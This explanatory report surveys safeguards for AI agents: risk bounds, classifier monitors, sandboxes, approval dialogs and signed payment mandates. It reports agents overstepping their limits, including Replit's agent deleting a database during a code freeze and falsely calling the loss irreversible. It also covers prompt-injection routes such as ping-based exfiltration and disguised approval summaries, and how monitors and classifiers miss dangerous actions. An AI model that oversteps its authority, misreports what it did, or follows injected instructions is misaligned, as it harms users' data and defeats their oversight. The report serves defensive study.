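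The monitor needs a failure rate for each tool it relies on, such as a program that removes confidential passages. An engineer runs the tool on N documents for which the right answer is known and counts k failures. The observed rate, k/N, may be too low by luck, so the engineer calculates an upper limit called a Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the failure rate u at which k or fewer failures would be just unlikely enough to rule out:

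Pr[at most k failures in N independent trials, if the true rate is u] = α.

With α = 0.05, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than u. If a tool fails on 5 of 1,000 documents, the observed rate is 0.5% and the bound is about 1.05%. With no failures, the bound reduces to the 3/n rule.

If the monitor uses ten tools with a 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one true rate is above its bound could be as high as 50%. The engineer can fix this by calculating each bound at 99.5% confidence, which makes the bounds higher.

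A classifier's score for a particular file needs a different check. A score of 0.45 is the probability that the file is confidential only if about 45% of the files with that score are confidential. The monitor can also accept a range of probabilities, such as 0.40 to 0.50. In either case, the numbers apply only to documents like those the engineer tested.

### The worst case over a series of actions

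*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* then combines these probabilities across all the agent's actions. In its main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the redacted version with file B, copies the merged file and sends it to a supplier. File A is confidential with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1.

| Step | The result is confidential if | Worst case | If independent |
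|---|---|---|---|
| Redact A | A is confidential and redaction fails | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Combine with B | the redacted A or B is confidential | 0.30 | 0.272 |
| Copy and send | the combined file is confidential | 0.30 | 0.272 |

The chance that two events both happen is at most the chance of the less likely one, so the worst case after redaction is 0.1. The chance that at least one of two events happens is highest when they never happen together, so the worst case after combining the files is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the owner blocks any file at or above 0.3, the combined file is blocked under the worst-case calculation but allowed under the one that assumes independence.

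The gap can be much larger. If a redaction tool fails on 10% of files, two independent runs would both fail on 1%. But when an agent runs the same tool twice on a file, the second run may miss everything the first one missed, which leaves the risk at 10%.

Adding up risks one step at a time can also overestimate the total. If the agent combines file B with a copy of the same file, the sum is 0.4, although the risk is still 0.2. An exact method avoids this by assigning a probability to every combination of true and false facts. It finds the assignment that makes a violation most likely while keeping the totals consistent with the measured rates. Three uncertain facts have eight combinations, but 40 have more than a trillion, too many to check before each action.

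The researchers therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which is 820 numbers for 40 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because a rule with more than two conditions can be split into steps that each combine two. For example, the probability that X or Y is true is the probability of X plus the probability of Y, minus the probability of both. The computer then searches for the highest risk among all sets of probabilities that pass certain consistency tests. One test is that no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative variance.

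Every real situation passes these tests, but so do some sets of numbers that no real situation could produce. The search covers all of them, so the highest risk it finds can be above the true worst case but never below it. This shortcut, called a semidefinite relaxation, may make the monitor block a file unnecessarily, but will not make it pass a file whose worst-case risk is above the limit.

### How the bound performed

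The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They generated the classifiers' error rates at random and left out runs too complex for the exact method. The table shows how many actions each method blocked, out of those whose exact worst-case risk was above 20%.

| Method | Intercode | ATBench |
|---|---|---|
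| Relaxation | 100% | 100% |
| Separate thresholds | 72% | 84% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60% | 88% |

The mathematics guarantees the relaxation's perfect score, so the experiment could only have confirmed it. The method also rarely blocked an action unnecessarily, which is more informative. At limits of 20% and 50%, all the actions it blocked on these two benchmarks were above the limit. At 80%, 98.3% of the actions it blocked on ATBench were. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier program that also doesn't assume independence. But nobody counted leaks of real secrets, and the results don't show how tight the bound is on longer runs.

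The bound can reach 100% when an agent merges many files. For example, 25 files at 4% each are enough, and the monitor would then block the package even if it was harmless. Knowing how the risks are related can lower the bound. If the owner knows that two messages about the same project tend to be confidential together, the bound in the first example falls from 0.70 to 0.59. In a test where all the files were related in this way, 98% of the relaxation's blocks were correct at the 20% limit, compared with 61% for a method that assumed independence.

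The limit applies to each run separately. If the owner sets it at 5% and the agent completes 100 runs a day, it allows an average of up to five leaks a day. She would need a much lower limit, or one that counts the risk from earlier runs, as the hospital's privacy budget does.

### When someone wants the classifier to fail

All these numbers depend on the strong assumption that an attacker cannot change how often each tool fails, even if the attacker knows the failure rates and the policy. The researchers suggest two ways to justify this assumption. The tools could process only material that no attacker can influence, or a classifier could be trained to withstand the particular changes an attacker can make. The researchers do not test whether either holds in practice.

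Both are hard to establish for an agent that reads strangers' messages. A prompt injection could make the agent replace customers' names with nicknames before the classifier checks the text, or try one confidential file after another until one received a low score. If the classifier misses 1% of confidential files and the owner has 1,000, about ten would pass, and the attacker may need only one. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated most of the classifiers they tried, which is a good reason not to take the assumption for granted.

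Without it, the monitor must use a 100% failure rate for every tool the attacker can influence. In the redaction example, this raises the worst case for the combined file from 0.30 to 1, so the agent can't send it. The calculation is still correct, but it can no longer justify taking a small risk.

Part of the protection remains exact. The monitor still tracks which files went into the package, and it can block anything derived from a file that a person has marked confidential, as in information-flow control. The bound is also still useful against accidental mistakes, such as an agent attaching the wrong notes, when no outsider can influence the agent or the files.

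### Proving that the filter ran

A failure rate applies only to a particular version of a tool. If the owner rents her agent from another company, she can't see whether the company runs the filter it advertises, an altered version or no filter at all. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets her check.

The company runs its agent and an open-source filter in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When the filter's code loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code. For each response, the hardware signs a statement containing that hash and a hash of the request and response. The owner can compute both hashes herself from the public code and her own copy of the conversation. If hers match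 the signed ones, she knows that the declared filter ran, and the company doesn't have to reveal how its agent works.

Jin and colleagues tried changing the filter's code, the signed statement and the response, and the check detected all 210 attempts. Generating responses and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the larger computer cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

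The proof does not show whether the filter's verdict was right. One of the filters in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. A response it wrongly approved would still come with a valid proof. Because the filter is public, a dishonest company could also test harmful responses against it in private until some got through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

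The owner must also trust the cloud provider that operates the hardware. In the experiments, the filter's model ran on an outside service. The proof showed that the program had called this service, but the owner would have to trust the service to run the right model.

### Encrypting what someone has tagged

Before an agent handles any data, an organisation can instead decide who may read each item. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tags every database cell with the people who may see it. When an agent fetches a cell, a separate tool encrypts the contents so that only those people can decrypt them. In one example, an assistant should send Alice the salary of Aron, whom she manages, but confuses him with Aaron. Alice receives Aaron's salary encrypted for his manager, so she can't read it.

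Like FIDES, AgentCrypt lets people read an answer calculated from several cells only if they may see every input, which prevents indirect leaks. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. Either figure would tell her something about Charlie's salary, so AgentCrypt encrypts the answer only for people who may see all three salaries.

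Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system in 914 scenarios, including deliberate attacks. The agents handled about 84% of them correctly, and the system protected the tagged data in all 914. The main attraction of such a design is that an agent's mistake spoils the task without revealing a secret.

The guarantee is only that the system enforces the tags it is given. When Karthikeyan and colleagues removed tags and made 120 requests for the affected cells, the system stopped every time without returning any data. But it cannot recognise a wrong tag. If the workshop has 200 confidential documents and a classifier tags 95% of them correctly, the system will share the other ten with anyone their incorrect tags allow, even when the encryption works perfectly.

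Tagging files in advance is still better than judging each one as the agent sends it, because the owner has time to review doubtful cases and a hijacked agent can't reword a document before the classifier reads it. However, an attacker may have written some of the documents.

### Turning a sentence into a policy

These systems enforce formal policies, but the owner gave her instruction in English: "Don't send suppliers anything confidential." Someone has to decide whether this covers a drawing with a customer's initials in the corner, and whether a delivery firm counts as a supplier.

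A correct translation would allow and forbid the same actions as the sentence in every situation the agent could reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that no program can check this with certainty because the sentence is ambiguous, so any automatic check is itself probabilistic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies translation as the bottleneck in giving agents formal guarantees. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations had the right meaning. The benchmark tested older models, including GPT-4o, on planning problems, so this range is a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate the owner's rule.

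Code can check a translation's form. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use a program to reject policies with invalid syntax or internal contradictions, but rely on a language model to judge the meaning. *interwhen* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that the code enforcing a policy meets a specification. However, a model writes that specification from the original text, and no proof shows that the two match.

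Mondl and colleagues translated 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of them by hand. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the translated policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The agents may have broken rules in those runs, for example by not asking for confirmation. But a faulty policy that forbade every change would have scored at least as well, and the experiment did not measure how much work the agents could still do.

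Palumbo and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had a model translate an airline's customer service rules into a policy ten times. They revised each policy until it agreed with a language model's judgement on every decision in a set of recorded conversations. On new tasks, agents completed every trial with three of the ten policies, as they did with a policy written by hand, but only 53% of trials with the worst.

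Most of the failures that Palumbo and colleagues traced came from one mistranslated rule. The airline required an acceptable reason for a cancellation only when the customer was relying on travel insurance, but the translated policy required one for every cancellation. The recordings contained three attempts to cancel, and the judge considered all three violations, so even a rule against all cancellations would have passed. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so both could misread the policy in the same way.

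People complain when a policy is too strict for them to get their work done, but a policy that is too loose may go unnoticed until something leaks. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models could explain access rules consistently and still fail to reproduce them, and warns that small differences can silently allow too much. Repeating the translation may not resolve this, since *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) notes that the same written rule can produce different policies on different runs.

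People therefore still have to check the result. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model only fills in a form for each sentence, and fixed code builds the policy from the forms. A model then turns each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence. Before the policy takes effect, a person reviews only the rules flagged as doubtful, which saves work but leaves the other rules unreviewed.

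Reviewing a random sample gives a clearer idea of how many errors remain. The agents in *ActPlane* (2026) translated 607 policies in 34 minutes, and people reviewed 100 of them. If reviewers found no errors in a random sample of that size, the 3/n rule would still allow for errors in up to about 3% of the policies, or about 18 of the 607.

The workshop's owner can avoid most of this by choosing a rule that needs less interpretation. "Send suppliers only files from the folder called For Suppliers" takes a few lines of code to enforce. She or an employee decides what goes into the folder, and a classifier can warn them about a file that looks confidential. A confidential file that the classifier misses leaks only if someone has also put it in that folder by mistake.

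## A coding agent that runs commands on a real machine

The workshop's owner could protect her confidential files with a single folder because her agent only had to send documents to suppliers. A coding agent needs much broader access. The developer who maintains the workshop's ordering website gives an agent jobs such as "add a page for the new chairs and publish it". The agent edits files, installs packages that strangers wrote, and runs shell commands. Even if someone proved the finished code correct, one of those commands could already have deleted the customer database or sent its password to an outsider.

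Reading a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean". Programmers use this command to remove temporary files, but it runs instructions stored in one of the project's files. In one project those instructions delete only temporary files, and in another they delete the source code and its entire history. A rule based only on the words "make clean" has to treat both projects the same way.

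The agent may cause such damage without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes safeguards for the company's coding agent and lists some of the company's own incidents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. Another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agents were trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

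### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which hosts both the agent and the apps it makes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, quotes a report that the agent deleted a database of executive contacts after he had worked with it for nine days. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything.

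The agent then told him that the deletion was irreversible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that Replit's rollback function had worked. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. A rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and discards all later work, so it cannot restore records added after the checkpoint.

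The code freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no code outside the model enforced it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to settings that let the agent write to live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores an instruction can damage only the development database.

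### Limits on files and the network

A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole machine by running the agent's commands in an isolated area, where fixed rules limit which files they can change and which network addresses they can contact. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. If the developer starts the agent in the website's folder and it tries to erase his whole disk, the sandbox blocks every deletion outside that folder, whether the agent made a mistake or followed a prompt injection.

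The sandbox doesn't check whether an action inside the folder is sensible, so the agent may still delete the website's code. By default, the sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks network access, while Claude Code's allows only approved addresses. But the agent can still send secrets to an approved site that accepts uploads, as code-sharing sites do.

Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious because users must configure each new capability, and says that any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. The developer's agent can't publish a page from a fully isolated sandbox, for example. People therefore add exceptions. Wang, Li and Tian warn that clicking "always allow" keeps widening an agent's permissions, and that there is no routine way to narrow them.

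### Checking every route out

A sandbox works only if it checks every route by which the agent can reach files, other programs and the network, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If it checks 99 routes out of 100, an attacker who finds the last one can use it every time, so the sandbox is not 99% effective.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar gap in Claude Code's approval system. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without asking. Ping first looks up the other computer's address, and an attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent hide secret keys in that lookup. The 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was also a failure of complete mediation.

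It is hard to be sure that a list of routes is complete. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none with a proof that its enforcement was correct. Most sandboxes also depend on an operating system that is far larger than seL4 and has no comparable proof. Sandboxes are deterministic controls, but usually not formal guarantees. The developer can shorten the list of routes by giving the agent less access. For example, if the agent doesn't need the network, he can disconnect it and not have to decide which addresses to allow.

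### A classifier that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to decide which actions can proceed without the user's approval. The agent can read files and edit project files without a check, but most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so neither of those can directly influence its decision.

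The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and is tuned to block actions when uncertain. If it would block an action, the second stage reasons about the action at length and may allow it. Anthropic published the error rates before and after adding the second stage.

| What Anthropic tested | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
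| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the interruptions, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

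The 17% comes from only nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could be as high as about 28% by the Clopper-Pearson bound. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it provides little evidence about dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. This limits the harm from a false alarm but also gives the agent more chances to get a dangerous action approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 43% of the time. Claude Code therefore stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session.

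The classifier did much worse on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it checked and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Complete mediation failed again here, because over a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Counting these edits, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. When an agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing a file.

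Ji and colleagues chose hard cases, so their figures don't contradict the 17%. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since they ran their tests in early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test set was new to Anthropic, which makes the improvement more convincing.

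In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, all 720 prompt injections failed against its newest models in auto mode. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, and Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before accepting that the problem is solved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Asking a person to approve each step

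Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user before running a command. A person who approves each step is also a probabilistic safeguard, whose miss rate researchers can measure. Users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to the later one. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't show that people are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands that appeared early in a session to about 5% for those that appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline that security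 researchers call approval fatigue.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer whose own database was at risk might look more closely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a product that interrupts people less. But real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the classifier.

Asking a person to review the commands that the classifier allowed would have caught few more dangerous ones. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. So the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous, much as Littlewood and Strigini's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

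Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

Even developers who carefully review an agent's code may approve its commands without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't make developers read the requests, since 70% of those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices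 involving agents approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked about every action allowed 40% of these seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then saw fewer requests than the first group but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of the excessive actions were minor, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight,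 and nobody risked real money or data.

People pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who read line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The website's developer would probably do better to review each finished change once, before it goes live, than to approve the 60 commands that produced it.

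### What the approval dialog shows

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong command if the approval dialog is misleading. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) explains that the agent often writes the summary the user sees. A hijacked agent can describe a harmful command as a routine test, or add enough harmless text to push the dangerous part off the screen.

Weng proposes a separate program that reads the actual command, shows its effects where the agent can't alter the display, and limits each approval to that exact command. If the program can't work out what a command does, it has to tell the user. Weng built the part that analyses commands and tested it on 1,330 known ways of misusing ordinary tools. It gave no warning for 10% of them, all of which used tools on its trusted list. It also marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. A shorter trusted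 list would catch more misuse but also produce more warnings that people would ignore.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that dialogs make clear whether an action can be undone. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. Software often offers to remember an approval, so a tired user can grant a permanent permission with one click.

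### Making mistakes reversible

The developer can tolerate a much higher miss rate if he can undo the damage. Suppose the agent attempts one seriously destructive action a month and the classifier misses 17% of them, or about two a year. Two misses a year are far too many if each permanently destroys records worth £50,000. But if he can restore the records with an hour's work costing £100, he loses about £200 a year, and the classifier is good enough.

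Several methods make this possible. A snapshot records the files just before a command runs, so that a program can restore them afterwards. A backup is a copy stored elsewhere, and access to it should require a password the agent doesn't have. With a staging copy, the agent works on a duplicate of the website, and only reviewed changes go to the live site. Delayed deletion hides a record at once but erases it only after, say, 30 days.

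These are deterministic controls, and the developer can test them by deleting something on purpose and restoring it. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose a day's orders. If the agent corrupts a few records each week and nobody notices for months, every backup the developer has kept may contain the errors.

Snapshots can also help a classifier by letting it check what a command did before deciding whether to keep the result. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox with no network, and writes a short report of what changed. A language model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

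The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The table shows how often each system failed to prevent the harm, and how often it blocked the command in the harmless version.

| System | Harm occurred | Harmless twin blocked |
|---|---|---|
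| No approval | 72% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 63% | 4% |
| Caper's model without the report | 18% | 62% |
| Caper | 8% | 1% |

For this comparison, auto mode used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 63% may not match what Anthropic's own version would achieve. The difference between the last two rows is more informative because both used the same model. Without the report, the model treated every command as suspect and blocked most of the harmless ones too.

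A fourth system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of what each command had changed and relied on the agent to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35% of the tasks, which is a good reason to have something other than the agent decide what to undo. Caper can also fail, because a harmful tool could behave well during the trial run and do its damage later. Neither benchmark used to test Caper included an attacker who adapted to it.

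Undoing a command restores files, but it can't recall a secret that has left the machine, so Caper turns off the network during the trial run, when nobody has yet judged the command. After a leak, the developer can change the database password, but he can't take back customer addresses that a stranger has already copied.

He therefore needs a barrier that protects secrets before the agent acts, and the simplest is to keep them away from the agent. The agent can build and test the new page on a staging copy filled with invented customers. A separate program can hold the live site's password and publish the page after he has reviewed it. If the agent then runs a command that sends the whole staging database to a stranger, no real customer's data is exposed.

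## Paying on a person's behalf

The website's developer can keep his agent from publishing to the live site, the most dangerous power it could have, but an agent that shops needs some power to spend money. Suppose the workshop's owner tells her agent, "Buy me a flight from Bristol to Dublin on 3 May, for no more than £100." Fares change by the hour, so the agent may have to pay while she is asleep.

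Ordinary code can check some parts of this task exactly, but not all of them.

| Question | Can code answer it exactly? |
|---|---|
| Did she authorise this agent to buy? | Yes, by checking a signature |
| Is the price at most £100? | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Is the seller one she allowed? | Yes, by looking it up in her list |
| Has the agent already bought a ticket? | Yes, if one program records every payment |
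| Is the seller honest? | No |
| Is this the flight she meant? | Only as far as she wrote down what she wanted |

She can remove most of the doubt about the seller by letting the agent buy only from three airlines she knows, though she may then miss a cheaper ticket elsewhere.

### How a signed authorisation works

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such purchases, in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures. A program computes a signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Changing the price in a signed message from £95 to £96 would make the signature invalid.

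A mandate is AP2's term for a signed authorisation. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which account. Either can be open, which means that it contains limits, or closed, which means that it covers one particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent uses them when the buyer is away:

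1. The agent drafts open mandates with the owner's limits, such as the permitted sellers, the £100 maximum and an expiry time.
2. A separate program called the trusted surface, which may not use a language model, shows her the limits. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs the mandates. Each one contains the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
3. The agent finds a ticket for £95, and the airline sends it a signed description of the flight and the price.
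4. The agent writes closed mandates for that ticket and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the airline's description, so neither works for any other purchase.
5. Her digital wallet provider checks the payment mandates against her limits and releases a payment token that works only for this purchase.
6. The airline checks the checkout mandates, and its payment processor confirms that the token matches the purchase before taking the money. Both return signed receipts.

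If the owner is present, she approves the actual ticket, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly.

Ordinary code has to do all the checking, and it must reject any limit it doesn't recognise. The wallet provider and the airline therefore act as reference monitors for the agent's purchases. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent still can't make a valid payment of £101 or pay a seller who isn't on the list, as long as the checks work and nobody has stolen the keys.

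But the checks could have bugs. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. If a program read a limit of 10,000 pence as 10,000 pounds, every signature would still be valid.

### Paying only once

A signature doesn't show whether an agent has used a mandate before. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2's signatures, keys and expiry times guarantee that a mandate is authentic, unaltered and still in date. All of that can still be true the second time an agent presents it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found ways to reuse mandates undetected in the first version of AP2. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences.

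A hijacked agent might still try to use one open mandate to buy £95 tickets from three airlines. AP2 requires the agent's software to refuse to sign a second purchase until it has a signed receipt showing that the first one failed. The model must not be able to alter these receipts. Ordinary code can enforce the rule by checking each purchase before signing it, but this code belongs to the agent's developer, who may get it wrong. The wallet provider may also reject overlapping payments, but AP2 doesn't require it to.

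It would be safer for the wallet provider to mark the mandate as used before releasing a token, because the provider would then catch every repeated attempt. This works only if all payments go through the same provider. If the owner allows cards from two providers, neither may know what the other has paid.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose a fake airline offers the flight for £60 and signs its offer, as any seller can. If the airline is on the owner's list, the payment passes every check and she loses £60. The agent drafts that list, so a scammer who fools the agent can get onto it before she signs. She sees the list on the trusted surface, but AP2 requires only an identifier and a name for each seller, and the web address is optional.

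Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them as high-risk in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. Without forging anything, an attacker may be able to manipulate a product listing, a tool's output or a message from another agent so that the user's agent correctly signs a purchase the user never wanted.

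The agent can also buy the wrong thing even when no attacker is involved. AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of product identifiers, which suits "these shoes in red or blue" better than a flight that arrives in time for the fair. If the owner doesn't specify an arrival time, an evening flight at £95 may satisfy all her limits. Developers can define new types of limit, such as the latest arrival time, but airlines must reject mandates that contain a type their software doesn't support. An airline that is unsure what the owner wants can ask her to confirm.

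Even the proof that she authorised the purchase may depend on trusting the agent's provider. AP2 lets the provider sign mandates with its own key after she gives her consent on the provider's screen. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for her consent.

### Mastercard's scheme and the state of adoption

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent works in much the same way. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of signed records. The first contains the user's public key. The user then signs either a finished purchase or a set of limits. If she signs limits, the agent later produces one record for the payment network and another for the seller, each containing only the details its recipient needs.

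Like Verifiable Intent, AP2 separates payment details from order details. The main difference is that Verifiable Intent always starts from a credential tied to the user's key, while AP2 also accepts the agent company's signature. Neither scheme can establish that an airline will honour its tickets.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both have strong commercial support. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Work on AP2 is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless login standards. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2, and Google is one of its partners, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*.

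PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in November that Mastercard had formed a broad partnership with OpenAI. But many standards are competing, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that none will win outright.

Actual use is harder to establish. When Aviv and colleagues published in August 2026, they still had no full public deployment of AP2 to study. Mastercard, which has an interest in promoting agent payments, reported that only one in ten people were willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

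### Scoring payments for fraud

Banks and card networks already use fraud scoring, a probabilistic safeguard, for what signatures can't verify. For each payment, a model estimates the probability of fraud from signals such as the amount, the buyer's device and habits, and earlier complaints about the seller. The bank then approves the payment, declines it or asks the buyer to confirm it. Fraud scoring can catch a fake airline that looks legitimate to the agent, because the bank may know that other customers never received their tickets.

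Agents make some of these signals less useful. A bank that normally recognises the owner's phone may see only a request from a data centre at three in the morning. PayPal says a common standard should fix, among other problems, the inconsistent signals that fraud-scoring systems receive. AP2 lets the trusted surface attach risk information to a payment mandate and the seller tell the bank that an agent made the purchase.

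To decide when to decline a payment, a bank has to weigh two costs. Let p be the probability of fraud, L the loss if the payment is fraudulent and c the cost of refusing an honest payment. Declining is cheaper on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c / (L + c).

If approving a fraudulent £95 payment would lose the full £95 and refusing an honest one costs £5 in lost business and annoyance, the bank should decline any £95 payment with more than a 5% chance of fraud.

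As with scam warnings, even a low error rate produces many false alarms because most payments are honest. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a scoring system catches 80% of frauds and wrongly declines 0.1% of honest payments. Out of a million £95 payments, it stops 80 of the 100 frauds, which saves £7,600, and refuses about 1,000 honest purchases, which costs £5,000 at £5 each. If it wrongly declined 0.2% of honest payments, it would cost more than it saved.

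Banks find false declines harder to count than fraud, because a customer whose payment fails may use another card and never tell the bank that the purchase was genuine.

### Getting the money back

Compensation, a third kind of protection, changes who bears a loss that the exact checks and the fraud score failed to prevent. If the owner paid the fake airline by card, she can ask her bank for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. Her bank recovers the money from the seller's bank through the card network, and the seller's bank then has to pursue the seller.

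A seller can contest a chargeback, and AP2's mandates and receipts give both sides evidence. These records would make it hard for the owner to deny that she authorised the purchase, but they wouldn't show that the airline provided a flight. If a real airline sold her agent a ticket for an evening flight that met all her limits, she would probably bear the loss.

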